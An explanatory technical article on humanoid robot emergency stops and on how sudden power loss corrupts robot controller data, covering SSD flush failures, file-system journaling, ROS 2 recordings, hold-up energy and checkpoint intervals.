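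If an operator stops a humanoid because somebody has walked in front of it, the robot is probably working properly and a gentle stop should work. But the operator may press the button because the robot is lurching after a sensor fault or a software error. A gentle stop would then rely on the same faulty sensor or software.

Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). They compared an ordinary industrial emergency stop with a test cell in which a G1 robot carried small cubes. In the ordinary system, two electrical switches called contactors cut the power, with a calculated dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The G1 cell relied on a wireless message, a computer without a safety rating and the robot's balance software, and nobody has established a failure rate for that combination.

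Ding and colleagues interrupted the communication link in four ways, three times each. The G1 came to a balanced standstill every time, within 1.3 s. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of staying upright in all twelve trials. The trials didn't test the harder case of a fault in the balance software itself.

A robot in mid-step has to put its foot down before it can stand still, and braking too sharply can make it fall. Ding and colleagues measured the G1's physical stop at 0.3 to 1.0 s, and calculated a worst-case total of about 1.1 s including detection and communication. At the standard approach speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers about 1.8 m in that time, which is more than the 1.5 m width of the test cell.

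Standing still under power also fits poorly with the rules for emergency stops. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but the motors stay powered while the robot stands, which is closer to category 2. The rules don't allow a category 2 stop to serve as an emergency stop.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping program for the G1 and two networks that estimate whether it will succeed. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates are favourable for five readings in a row. Otherwise it damps its joints. In simulation, the stopping program succeeded from 96.4% of nearly 180,000 starting states, with success falling off at around 2 to 3 m/s. In a separate simulated test, 31 of the 797 stops that failed had passed the check.

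On a real G1, Long and colleagues triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of five movements. The robot failed in 28 of 30 attempts at the hardest movement and in one to three of 30 attempts at each of the three easiest. For the second hardest, the paper gives a failure rate of 50%, but its list of counts shows only one failure in 30. The check and the stopping program both depend on the robot's own tilt and joint sensors, so one wrong tilt reading could cause a bad stop and also let it pass the check.

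Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, propose triggering the stop before the robot reaches a state from which it can't stop safely. On data from a real G1, their monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but only 70% of safe ones, so it would often stop the robot needlessly. With a stricter setting in simulation, it caught more than 99% of unsafe states, which they argue satisfies SIL 2, an industrial reliability level. Ding and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote that paper, say that such a monitor can't by itself justify certification. Their caution seems right, since accuracy in simulation doesn't account for the chance that the monitor's hardware fails.

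The usual solution is to give the gentle stop a time limit, like the timer that backs up a category 1 stop on a robot arm. A separate safety controller cuts motor power once the robot is down or the time runs out, whatever the balance software is doing.

Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, could fall if it lost communication with its earlier safety controller, which was outside the robot, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which works even if the connection fails.

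A time limit still leaves some risk. Suppose the limit is 1.5 s and the balance software freezes while an 80 kg robot is walking at 1 m/s. The robot might travel 1.5 m before the power goes off and then topple another 1.8 m, so it could reach someone 3 m away. A limit of 0.8 s would shorten that distance, but it would also make a healthy robot fall if it needed a full second to stop. The hard cut stops a faulty robot from walking on, but the fall may still release most of the 700 J. People therefore have to stay out of reach, and Agility has kept its deployed Digits behind barriers. The company wants its next model to work without barriers, at a safe distance from people.

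### The planned standard, ISO 25785-1

Most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or statically stable, as IEEE (2025), the engineering association, noted in its report on humanoid standards. BSI, the British standards body, points out that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the service-robot standard ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

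ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for dynamically stable industrial robots. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, the remaining steps are a wider round of comments and voting, then final approval and publication. ZDNet Korea reported that Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 expects publication around May 2028 and said more than 120 experts from 17 countries were involved. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that work on a European version began in January 2026.

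The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it does not cover robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A separate Part 2 will cover complete installations.

Other standards are further along. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reported on an international standard for testing how walking robots perform on stairs, slopes and obstacles, but the standard doesn't cover how to stop them safely. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives their recommended top speed near people as 0.5 m/s. At that speed, the robot in the earlier example would need to place its foot only about 15 cm ahead to stop. But if it lost motor power, it would still release nearly as much energy in falling as it would at 1 m/s, because almost all of that energy comes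 from its height.

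## What a sudden loss of power does to memory

A power cut stops a robot's computer as well as its motors, and whatever the computer was saving at that moment remains unfinished.

A sudden loss of power can harm the robot's data in three ways. Recent data may disappear because it never reached the disk. A file that the controller was rewriting may end up part old and part new. The power loss may also damage data that the controller saved months earlier and wasn't using when the power failed.

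Losing recent data is usually the mildest of these failures. If the palletizing arm restarts with a saved count of 30 when there are 36 boxes on the pallet, its memory is out of date, but everything in it was true about a minute earlier. An operator can count the boxes and correct the number. A file that is part old and part new describes a situation that never existed, and it may look normal. Damage to older data can stay hidden until the robot next opens the file.

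### The path of one write

Suppose the palletizing program saves its count after box 37. The number passes through several temporary stores on its way to flash memory, and whether it survives depends on how far it has got when the power fails.

When a robot's program saves data, the data first goes into a buffer, a part of the program's own memory where small items wait until there are enough to pass on together. The program then hands them to the operating system, such as Linux, which copies them into a cache in RAM and reports that the write has succeeded, even though nothing has reached the disk yet. Linux usually writes cached data to the disk within about half a minute. If the program crashes in the meantime, the operating system still writes the data out, but a power cut erases the cache. A program can therefore survive many crashes in testing and still lose data the first time the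 robot loses power.

To add data to a log, the file system, the part of the operating system that organises files, has to change the disk in several places. It writes the data itself, the file's new length and an updated record of free space. If the power fails after the length has changed but before the data is written, the file ends in garbage. Many file systems therefore keep a journal. They first write the intended changes to a reserved area of the disk and mark the entry as complete, and only then make the changes. After a power cut, the file system repeats the changes in complete entries and discards any unfinished entry. Most file systems usually journal only bookkeeping, such as file lengths and free space, because journaling the contents of files as well would mean writing everything twice. A file can therefore contain a mixture of old and new data after a power cut even if the bookkeeping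 is correct.

The data now reaches the drive. A solid-state drive (SSD) stores data in flash and normally has its own RAM cache, which also loses its contents in a power cut. *Understanding the Robustness of SSDs under Power Fault* (Zheng, Tucek and colleagues, 2013) explains that flash chips write whole pages, typically of 4 KB, and can erase only much larger blocks. An SSD therefore writes the new count to an empty page instead of overwriting the old one, and updates a table that maps each address to the page holding its data. The drive also keeps recent changes to this table in RAM. If the power fails before it saves them to flash, the drive may find the old page on restart, even though the new one is in flash. If the table itself is damaged, the drive may be unable to find files that are physically intact.

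| Where the new data is | What a power cut leaves |
|---|---|
| Program's buffer | Nothing; a program crash also erases it |
| Operating system's cache | Nothing, though the data would survive a program crash |
| File system's journal | Complete entries, which the file system then carries out |
| Drive's cache | Nothing, unless the drive has reserve power |
| Flash, but not yet in the mapping table | Possibly only the old version |
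| Flash and saved mapping table | The new version, barring damage to the cells or the table |

A power failure can also damage older data in flash memory. Many chips store two bits in each cell, and makers usually assign the two bits to different pages. Writing the second page can disturb the first, so if the power fails while the robot is adding to its log, it could lose last year's calibration data stored in the same cells.

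### Flush commands and the order of writes

On Linux, a program can send its data to permanent storage with a command called fsync. The operating system writes the file's cached data to the drive, makes the drive empty its own cache into flash, and waits for confirmation before letting the program continue. This is called flushing. The data should survive a power cut once fsync has finished successfully, but any of it could be lost before then.

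Programs don't flush after every write because flushing takes time. Small Datum (2026), a blog on database performance, measured almost one millisecond per flush (fsync) on a consumer SSD. That delay is negligible for an arm that places a box every ten seconds and flushes once per box, but a controller that recorded its joint angles a thousand times a second and flushed each reading would spend nearly all its time waiting.

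The order in which data reaches storage matters too. Suppose a mobile robot saves a new map and then changes a settings file to make that map the current one. Operating systems and drives often rearrange writes to save time, so the new settings may reach storage before the map. If the power fails in between, the robot restarts with settings that refer to a map it doesn't have. The program can prevent this by waiting until the map has been flushed to storage before changing the settings.

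Many programs replace a file by emptying it and then writing the new contents into it. A power cut between these steps leaves the file empty, so the robot has neither version. University of Washington's *Lecture*, a set of course questions on crashes, compares this method with a safer one, in which the program writes the new contents to a temporary file, flushes it to disk, and then renames it to replace the old file. On file systems that keep a journal, the rename normally either happens completely or doesn't happen, so the program finds either the whole old version or the whole new one. The program should also flush the directory, which lists the file names, because otherwise the rename may not have reached the disk when the power fails.

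### Four seconds of lost data

A mobile robot is drawing a map and recording a log, and together they produce 2 MB of data per second. Its last completed flush was 4 s before the power failed. The robot may then lose up to

2 MB/s × 4 s = 8 MB

The actual loss may be smaller because the operating system and the drive also write data out on their own. When the power fails, perhaps 0.5 MB is in the program's buffer, 5 MB in the operating system's cache and 1.5 MB in the drive's cache, while 1 MB has already reached flash. The robot is certain to lose the 7 MB in the buffer and caches. It keeps the other 1 MB only if the file system's records and the drive's mapping table both include it, and that data may have been recorded at any point in the four seconds.

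Data is only guaranteed to survive a power cut once the flush that saves it has finished. If the robot starts a flush every 5 s and each one takes 0.1 s, the worst moment for a power cut is just before a flush finishes. The robot could then lose everything since the previous flush began, which is 5.1 s of data, or 10.2 MB at 2 MB/s. Flushing every second would cut this to 2.2 MB.

If a robot driving at 1 m/s loses four seconds of map data, it can drive through those four metres of corridor again to replace it, but it can't recreate the log of those four seconds.

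### Cutting the power to solid-state drives

All of this assumes that a drive has stored the data when it confirms a flush. Zheng and colleagues tested that assumption on 15 SSDs from five makers. They built a circuit that cut the drive's power while the test computer kept running, and used it more than 3,000 times. In most tests, the computer wrote several streams of 4 KB records to random places on the drive, which the researchers considered the hardest workload for an SSD, and the power failed at a random moment. The computer sent a flush command with every write. Each record contained a checksum (a number calculated from the data and used to detect changes), the time and the address where it belonged, so a program could tell after the power came back whether a record was damaged, missing or out of order.

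Thirteen of the 15 drives lost or damaged data that should have survived. The most common fault, found on eight drives, was that a confirmed write had vanished or an older one had taken its place. On the worst drives, this happened hundreds of times per power cut. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these drives held recent writes in their caches to run faster, despite the flush commands.

Three drives produced torn writes, in which new data replaced only part of a record. There were 72 torn writes in 441 power cuts, or about one for every six. In one pattern, the first 3,584 bytes of a 4,096-byte record were new and the last 512 were old.

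A torn write like this could be dangerous on the palletizing arm. Suppose the arm stores the positions of all 60 boxes in one file, with 64 bytes for each position, so the file fits in one 4 KB page. Somebody moves the pallet by 11 cm, and the program starts to overwrite all the positions. If the power fails with only the first 3,584 bytes updated, the file holds 56 new positions and 4 old ones. The arm later places 56 boxes correctly and the last four 11 cm out of place, perhaps partly over the edge. Each position looks reasonable on its own, so the program would not reject any of them. A checksum over the whole file would reveal the mixture, but the robot would still need a second copy to restore the right values.

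Two drives suffered much worse damage. One, a 256 GB drive, lost access to 30.5% of its data after only eight power cuts. The researchers suspect damage to the drive's internal records, because so many cells are unlikely to have failed at once. The other drive stopped working after 136 cuts, and all its data was lost.

Price didn't predict which SSDs would pass. The two most expensive both produced torn writes. Four had some protection against power loss, but two of those failed. The other two, both the same model, passed all 205 cuts they went through between them. That is a good result, although a model that failed in 1.5% of cuts would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 205. The researchers also tested two hard disks, much more briefly. The cheaper one returned writes out of order, but the expensive one passed.

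The test kept the drives writing constantly, so its results don't mean that a robot has a 13 in 15 chance of losing data whenever its power fails. A robot that records video and maps all day is closer to those conditions than an arm that saves one number every ten seconds, whose drive is usually idle when the power fails. *Investigating Power Outage Effects on Reliability of Solid-State Drives* (2018) reproduced the gradual voltage drop of a real outage and found that the failure rate depended heavily on the workload. The 2013 experiment also used old models, from 2009 to 2012. *Reliability Analysis of SSDs Under Power Fault* (Zheng, Tucek and colleagues, 2016) extended the test to 17 drives from six makers, and 14 of them failed.

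Newer drives can have the same problem. In February 2022, the SSD enthusiast Russ Bishop tested four consumer drives that use NVMe, the current standard connection for fast SSDs. According to Neowin's *Your SSD can lose data on power outage even after proper flushing*, he pulled the cable by hand after each drive confirmed a flush. A Samsung and a Western Digital drive kept the data, while an SK Hynix and a Sabrent drive lost it. Tom's Hardware's *Some Consumer NVMe SSDs Reportedly More Prone To Data Loss* called this not entirely unexpected, since none of the four had capacitors for a full protection feature. One reader disagreed and quoted the NVMe specification, which requires a flush to move the cached data to non-volatile memory. The reader is right on that wording, because a drive without reserve power can still meet the requirement by taking longer to confirm the flush.

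Four drives are too few to say how common the fault is today. Buyers also have little information about which drives are affected. The Eclectic Light Company's *How to prevent errors on SSDs* (2022) notes that reviewers don't normally test for the fault, and that some external drives, including some of the more expensive ones, lack the necessary safeguards.

*On Fault Tolerance of Data Storage Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have since used the same kind of power-cutting circuit on dozens of SSDs and found similar faults. The overview concludes that a system shouldn't rely on overwriting a single copy of its data, and adds that these findings have increased interest in protection against power loss. A robot maker can now choose a drive with such protection, but would be wise to test that exact model by cutting its power, as Zheng and colleagues recommended in 2013.

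Many smaller robots store their files on an SD card or on eMMC, a flash chip soldered to the circuit board. Both have a small controller that maps addresses to flash pages, so they can in principle develop the same faults as SSDs. SSD failure rates don't apply to them, though, because their controllers and caches are different.

### Programs that rely on the wrong guarantee

Even a drive that handles every flush correctly can't protect a program that flushes at the wrong moment or not at all. In *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (2014), Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 11 widely used programs, mainly databases and other data storage tools.

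The researchers simulated crashes in software instead of cutting power. Their tool, ALICE, recorded each program's file operations and worked out the states in which a crash could have left the disk. It then rebuilt these states one by one and checked whether the program could still find its data. This method can find rare cases that thousands of real power cuts might miss, but it can't show how often they occur. The researchers also assumed worst-case file system behaviour, including some that was uncommon at the time.

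ALICE found 60 weak points in the code of 11 programs. Twelve could cause data loss and 25 could stop a program from opening its data. Another five could give wrong results without an error message. LevelDB, a small database, could fail to handle garbage left at the end of its log after a crash. Seven of the programs had trouble recovering if their writes reached the disk out of order.

The number of weak points that could cause failures depended on the file system. Of the 60, 17 could do so on ext4, a common Linux file system, in the configuration the team examined, compared with 31 on btrfs, another Linux file system, and 10 on an older file system set to journal the contents of files as well. A robot program that has survived years of power cuts may therefore start losing data when its maker moves it to a computer with a different file system, even if the program itself hasn't changed.

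Full journaling can slow a computer down a lot. Pillai (2017) presented an experimental file system that keeps a program's writes in order and runs about as fast as ext4, so keeping writes in order may now mean giving up less speed.

SQLite, a database that stores everything in one file, did well in the 2014 study. In its usual mode, it had one weakness, which its developers didn't consider a violation of SQLite's guarantees. The study found none when SQLite used a write-ahead log, a separate file that receives every change before the main database does. However, programmers who build SQLite into a robot can change these settings.

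### Robot recordings without an ending

Many robots run on ROS 2, a free set of software tools. Its recorder, described in *Rosbag2*, stores sensor readings, commands and other messages in files called bags, which engineers use to find out what a robot did and why.

The recorder's default file format is MCAP. An MCAP file begins with eight fixed bytes and a short header, followed by the messages. An optional summary comes next, with an index of where each group of messages is. The file ends with a footer, which gives the summary's location, and the same eight bytes it began with. The index comes after the messages because the recorder can't list their positions until it has written them. A program that uses the index starts reading at the end of the file.

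Suppose the mobile robot has been recording at 2 MB/s for ten minutes when the power fails. It loses the last 8 MB of 1,200 MB, so more than 99% of the recording survives. But the recorder never wrote the index, the footer or the closing bytes, and under the MCAP specification a file without its proper ending is malformed. A program that requires the footer rejects the whole recording. The MCAP library for Rust, documented in Docs.rs' *mcap 0.25.0*, has a specific error for a missing footer.

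It also has a setting that accepts damaged files without the closing bytes. The viewer made by Foxglove, the company behind MCAP, warns that such a file is unindexed and may be slow, according to the *MCAP File Indexing Guide*. So a recording that looks ruined in one program may only be slow in another.

The messages are recoverable because every record in an MCAP file starts with its type and length. A program can start at the first record and jump from each one to the next until the data runs out. MCAP's *CLI* describes a command, "mcap recover", that copies the readable records to a new file and builds a new index. It returns code 0 if it saved every record, 3 if it lost some and 1 if it could save nothing. An engineer who recovers bags with a script should check this code, because a recovered file opens normally even if its last seconds are missing.

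Foxglove's *Introducing the MCAP File Format* explains that a recording remains readable when its end is missing because the recorder only ever adds to the end of the file. This doesn't repair damage in the middle. MCAP normally groups messages into chunks and can store a checksum with each chunk, which shows which chunks are bad. According to ROS 2's *rosbag2_storage_mcap*, two of the recorder's presets leave out the chunk checksums to save computing time, including "fastwrite", which is meant for robots with little computing power.

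Chunks also affect how much of the log a power cut erases. The recorder holds a chunk in memory until it reaches a set size, which is 786,432 bytes in one of ROS 2's examples. At 2 MB/s, the chunk fills in 0.4 s. On a robot that logs only 10 KB/s, the same chunk takes 79 s to fill, so a power cut could erase more than a minute of the log even if the operating system and the drive wrote everything out immediately. Smaller chunks, or none, reduce this loss.

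ROS 2 used to store bags in SQLite by default and still offers it as an option. By default, SQLite flushes data to disk to protect completed changes, as avi.im explains, but ROS 2's recorder turns this off for speed and keeps the journal in RAM. MCAP's *Comparison of Rosbag2 Storage Plugins* warns that an interruption can then corrupt the entire file. A "resilient" setting switches to a write-ahead log, so only the last few groups of messages should be lost in a power cut. Foxglove's *MCAP as the ROS 2 Default Bag Format* cites the risk of corruption as one reason for the change to MCAP. Foxglove has an obvious interest in that argument, but ROS 2's own documentation gives the same warning about SQLite.

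Splitting a recording into shorter files is an easy precaution. According to ROS 2's *rosbag2 storage sqlite3*, a crash endangers only the current file if splitting is on. If the robot in the example started a new file every minute, at most 120 MB would be at risk. A power cut might endanger slightly more, because part of the previous file could still be in the operating system's cache.

Recovery doesn't always work well. In *rosbag reindex only ignores the last 90% of the bag file*, a user of the older ROS 1 had a 29 GB recording that hadn't finished correctly, and didn't say why. The standard repair command restored only the first 3.5 GB. Someone replied that the command's repair abilities were limited and mentioned a similar case in which another user had recovered almost everything. The original file of a damaged recording is therefore worth keeping, even if the first repair attempt recovers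 very little.

### What the losses mean for a robot

A map file that mixes two versions is harder to deal with than one that lacks the last few metres. When a robot returns to a familiar place, mapping software often shifts large parts of the map to correct drift in its earlier estimates. If half of the file predates this correction, a doorway may appear half a metre from its real position, and the robot may plan a route through a wall.

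Calibration data rarely changes, so a power cut rarely interrupts a save. But an intact file can still be dangerous if its values are out of date. Suppose a technician fits a gripper that is 6 cm longer and enters the new length, but the power fails before the controller writes it to permanent storage. On restart, the controller reads the old length and lowers the gripper 6 cm too far, into the box.

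A controller can also restart with an old zero point for a joint. On an arm with a 100:1 gearbox, one turn of the motor moves the joint by 3.6°. If a technician has replaced the motor since the zero point was saved, the error could be a whole motor turn, or more than 9 cm at the end of a 1.5 m arm. If the zero-point file is missing or its checksum is wrong, the controller can keep the arm still until someone sets the zero point again. This takes time, but it is safer than starting with a wrong value that looks plausible.

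The saved box count will be wrong if the power fails after the arm releases a box but before the program saves the new number. If this happens at box 37, there are 37 boxes on the pallet and 36 in the file. If the program instead saves the number before the arm releases the box, a power cut in between leaves the count one too high, and the robot may then leave a hole in the layer. With one box every ten seconds and a flush that takes a millisecond, a power cut at a random moment has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling between the two steps. If the program saves only after each full layer of 12, the count will be wrong after most power cuts.

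The log of an incident is the hardest to replace. Its most useful part is usually the last few seconds, which are also the least likely to have reached flash. The incident may even cause the power cut, for example if a collision tears out the robot's battery cable. ROS 2's recorder has a "snapshot mode" that keeps only the latest messages in memory and writes them to disk on request, such as after an error. This saves space, but if the power fails before the request, the whole record of the event is lost.

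An emergency stop normally leaves the computer on, so the recorder can still finish its file. ROS 2 provides a stop command that closes the current recording file, called a bag, and writes its metadata. After an accident, once everyone is safe, a technician should therefore stop the recorder and copy the file before anyone switches off or unplugs the robot.

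## How controllers save their state before power is gone

A controller that still has power for a few seconds can finish the writes that a sudden cut would interrupt. If an operator switches the robot off through a menu, the controller has as long as it needs. If someone turns off the main switch or the mains fails, a capacitor or battery has to power the controller for those few seconds.

### An orderly shutdown

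Suppose a shift ends with 36 boxes on the pallet and the operator chooses "shut down" on the teach pendant. The controller then runs through a fixed sequence of steps.

| Step | What happens | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop motion | The arm comes to rest and its brakes close | Joint positions saved during a movement would soon be wrong |
| 2. End tasks | The controller halts its programs and closes any recording | A running program could change the count after the save |
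| 3. Save state | It writes the count, the place in the program and the joint positions to files | These values no longer change |
| 4. Flush | It waits until the drive confirms that the data is in flash | Until then, the data may still be in a cache |
| 5. Close the file system | It finishes the disk's bookkeeping and marks the disk as properly closed | No program will write to the disk again |
| 6. Signal | The display shows that it is safe to switch off | The operator can't see whether the earlier steps have finished |
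| 7. Remove power | The operator or a relay cuts the supply | Nothing in volatile memory still matters |

The motors have stopped by the end of step 1, so nobody near the arm has to wait for the save. At the next start, the mark from step 5 shows that the disk is in order. If the mark is missing, the operating system treats the last shutdown as a crash and repairs the file system first.

On a controller with no reserve power, pulling the plug skips steps 2 to 6. Turning off the main switch of a large industrial controller is less drastic because the cabinet contains some reserve energy. On ABB's IRC5, the switch normally triggers an automatic save, according to a reply to Emanuele in *Shutdown main computer RW5.61*. The reply still recommends the shutdown command, in case the power supply is faulty. A user in *Recommended approach to shut down IRC5 Compact* recalled that ABB had removed this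 command in software version 5.60 and brought it back in version 6. The command is useful because the mains still powers the computer during the save, which would depend entirely on the reserve if someone turned off the main switch instead.

### Hold-up energy

The energy that keeps a controller running after its supply fails is called hold-up energy. A capacitor with capacitance *C*, charged to a voltage *V*, stores ½*CV*². Its voltage falls as it discharges, and below a certain level the computer's electronics stop working. The usable energy is therefore the difference between the energy at the starting voltage *V*₁ and at the lowest working voltage *V*₂:

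*E* = ½*C*(*V*₁² − *V*₂²)

For a 10-farad capacitor bank that falls from 24 V to 18 V, this gives

*E* = ½ × 10 × (24² − 18²) = 1,260 J

A computer that draws 40 watts uses 40 joules a second, so it can run for about 31 s. The bank then still holds 1,620 J, more than half its initial energy, but the computer can't use it. Electronics that worked down to 12 V would get 2,160 J from the same bank and run for 54 s.

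Using less power also gives the controller more time to save. Siemens' *SIMATIC IPC* (2016), a guideline for protecting the company's industrial PCs against power failures, describes a power supply that sends a warning signal when the mains fails. The PC's circuit board then switches off everything it doesn't need within a few milliseconds and uses the remaining energy to save the data. If this cut the load from 40 W to 10 W, the 31 s would become 126 s.

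The PCs can save their most important values in non-volatile RAM, which is as easy to write to as ordinary RAM but keeps its contents without power. This memory is expensive, so Siemens fits only 128 to 512 KB. That is plenty for a box count, a place in the program and a set of joint angles, but a mobile robot's map may not fit.

Whether 31 s is enough depends on how much the controller has to write. Saving a 500 MB copy of its memory at 20 MB/s, for example, takes 25 s, which is short enough while the capacitors are new. If ageing reduces their capacitance by 30%, the bank delivers only 882 J and the computer runs for 22 s, so the power fails before the last 60 MB reach the disk. The robot would work normally until the save failed, so nobody would have a reason to suspect the capacitors.

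Batteries store far more energy than capacitors in the same space. Siemens calculates that a 24 V battery rated at 1.2 ampere-hours holds 103,680 J, which would run the 40 W computer for about 43 minutes. But batteries lose capacity with age, and they lose it faster when they are hot or charged often. Siemens recommends buying a larger battery than the job requires, or testing it regularly and replacing it early. Capacitors tolerate heat and repeated discharge better. They also recharge quickly, which helps if the mains fails twice in a few minutes.

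A controller with spare energy doesn't have to shut down as soon as the power dips. In Siemens' example, a large motor pulls down a factory's voltage whenever it starts. The PC is meant to keep running through a failure of several seconds and shut down only if the power stays off. The software can start the shutdown after a set time or when the stored charge falls below a set level, but either setting has to leave enough energy for the whole sequence. With the 10-farad bank, a 25 s save at 40 W uses 1,000 J of the 1,260 J, so the controller can wait only about 6 s before starting the save.

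When KUKA's KR C4 controller loses mains power, it waits a few seconds for the power to return. If the power stays off, batteries keep the controller running until it has saved its data, including the positions of the joints. On an arm whose sensors measure only the motor's angle within one turn, the controller can also use a saved position to work out which turn the motor was on.

ABB calls the capacitor in its IRC5 a backup energy bank. ABB's *Replacement Of Backup Energy Bank* shows it as a replaceable part in the controller cabinet or, on the two-cabinet version, in the drive cabinet. According to a reply to Carmila in *UPS for IRC 5*, the computer writes an image, a file that describes the whole system, as it powers down, and starts from that image when the power returns.

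### ABB's event 20195

If that save fails, the controller logs event 20195, "System data from last shutdown is lost", at the next start, according to ABB's *Trouble shooting, IRC5* (2010). It then starts with the last good system data, and the message gives the date that data was saved. Technicians have to redo any changes they have made since then to the configuration or the robot's programs.

The probable causes, according to ABB, are that the backup energy bank ran out of charge during the shutdown or that the disk was full. In the manual, ABB tells the technician to look for other messages from the same time and check the free disk space. If the older data is acceptable, the technician can confirm it with a special restart called a B-restart. Otherwise, the technician has to reinstall the system. ABB's *Troubleshooting IRC5* (2018), a later edition, calls this restart "revert to last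 auto saved". The controller also goes back to older data if the saved file has invalid contents or if somebody has moved or deleted it.

According to a reply to Dustin in *System failure!*, the image includes the loaded programs and configuration, the point the programs have reached, and the path the arm is following. These are consistent with each other because they all come from the same moment. Restoring an older complete image is therefore safer than starting with half of a new one.

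Old data can be dangerous even if it is complete. Suppose the factory installs a steel post beside the pallet on Tuesday, and a technician changes the program so that the arm goes around it. On Friday the power fails, the save fails too, and the controller returns to Monday's image. Everything in that image is consistent, but the program would drive the arm into the post. This is a good reason to make a person accept the old data before the robot runs. The date is probably the most useful part of the message, because the technician can use it to work out which changes to look for.

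The 2018 edition also has warnings about the energy bank. If the bank's voltage is too low, ABB describes the effect as "No system consequence" but adds that the controller won't save any changes at power-off. The robot still runs as usual, as it did with the shrunken capacitors in the earlier example, so an operator may be tempted to ignore the warning. ABB tells technicians to do a controlled shutdown before they work on the fault, so that the controller saves its data while it still has mains power.

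In *System Failure after power loss*, one of several cases users have reported on ABB's forum, a robot sometimes logged event 20195 after losing power for a few seconds to a few hours. The disk had about 30 MB free, slightly above the 25 MB at which ABB's controller gives its first warning, so a full disk was possible but not the obvious cause. Someone who replied suspected the energy bank and pointed out that it is separate from the battery for the joint sensors, which the user had been thinking of. The logged message dated the last good data to 01:00:03 on 1 January 1970. Many computers count time from the start of 1970, so the controller probably had no valid date for that data.

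Another robot logged the event on 15 June 2019 and went back to data from 5 June. Its owner, writing in *System Failure*, was puzzled that the event log also had a gap of about ten days, although the robot had been working throughout. The gap matches the time between the two dates, so the failure may have erased the log entries too, including some of the evidence about its cause.

In *Where can I find the "last good system data" files*, a user found that the last good data was almost a year old. A reply explained that the controller writes this file only when someone shuts it down, so a robot that runs nonstop for a year may have an older copy than robots that are shut down more often. Its owner can limit the loss by making a separate backup after every program change and storing it on another computer.

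### Saving without a warning

Reserve energy doesn't help if the capacitor has aged or a collision tears out the cable between the battery and the computer. Programs can still protect their data by saving it atomically, so that each save either takes effect completely or leaves the old data as it was. All the usual methods do this by never overwriting the only good copy.

Writing a new file, flushing it and then renaming it over the old one is the simplest method for a map or a settings file. For small values that change often, a controller can alternate between two copies. Each copy has a serial number, which goes up with every save, and a checksum:

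| | Serial number | Box count | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 1,036 | 36 | Correct |
| Copy B | 1,037 | 37 | Wrong, because the power failed during the write |

At the next start, the controller ignores any copy with a wrong checksum and uses the valid copy with the highest serial number. Here it uses copy A and starts with a count of 36. The next save goes to copy B, so copy A stays intact until the new copy is complete. The same method would protect the file of 60 box positions from a torn write. The two copies should be on separate chips if possible, because a power cut during a write to flash can damage nearby data.

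A write-ahead log works like a file system's journal, but it protects the program's own data. The program flushes each change to the log before updating the stored data, and after a power cut the controller reapplies the logged changes.

The power may also fail during this recovery, so the controller must be able to repeat it safely. An entry such as "set the count to 37" gives the right result however often the controller applies it. With "add one to the count", repeating an interrupted recovery could add one twice and leave a count of 38.

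A log can also help if the power fails between opening the gripper and saving the new count. The program can log "about to release box 37" before it opens the gripper and "released box 37" afterwards. If the last entry is "released box 37", there are 37 boxes on the pallet. If it is "about to release box 37", the box may or may not have left the gripper, so the controller needs to read the gripper's sensor or have an operator look at the pallet.

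Siemens' guideline also describes a write filter, which redirects programs' disk writes to RAM. The disk is unchanged after a restart, and a power cut can't leave a half-finished file on it. But the filter also discards useful changes, so a palletizing controller would have to keep its count somewhere else, such as non-volatile RAM.

### How often to make a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the robot needs to restart from a given moment. Saving checkpoints more often takes time away from the robot's work but reduces how much work is lost in a failure. John Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) gives a simple formula for estimating the best time between checkpoints.

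Let *s* be the time one save takes, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between saves. Saving takes up a fraction *s*/*T* of the robot's time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so it costs *T*/2 of work every *M*, a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*sM*)

If a save takes 0.5 s and the robot fails once every 100 hours, or 360,000 s, then *T* = √(2 × 0.5 × 360,000) = 600 s, or 10 minutes. Over 100 hours with one failure, the costs are:

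| Interval between saves | Time spent saving | Work lost in the failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 50.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 0.8 minutes | 30 minutes | 30.8 minutes |

The interval doesn't matter much near the best value. Saving every 5 or every 20 minutes would raise the total only from 10 minutes to 12.5, so a rough guess at the failure rate is enough to choose the interval. If the robot can keep working during a save, each save takes up less working time and the best interval is shorter.

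The formula assumes that the robot can redo lost work. This is roughly true of a robot that is learning to grasp objects, because it can repeat five minutes of practice. It isn't true of the palletizing arm, because the boxes stay on the pallet when the controller loses its count. At one box every ten seconds, the arm can fill a pallet in the 10 minutes between saves. Its program should save the count after every box and use the 10-minute schedule only for larger data that the robot can recreate.

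The values in a checkpoint must also come from the same moment. If the controller saves the box count from after box 37 but the program position from before it, the robot may place the next box correctly and then record it wrongly. Writing all the values to one file with one checksum avoids this. Keeping a few older checkpoints is also sensible, because the newest may contain a fault that the robot developed before the save.

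### Treating every stop as a crash

A program that can recover from a power cut at any moment doesn't strictly need an orderly shutdown. In *Crash-Only Software* (2003), George Candea and Armando Fox proposed programs that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering.

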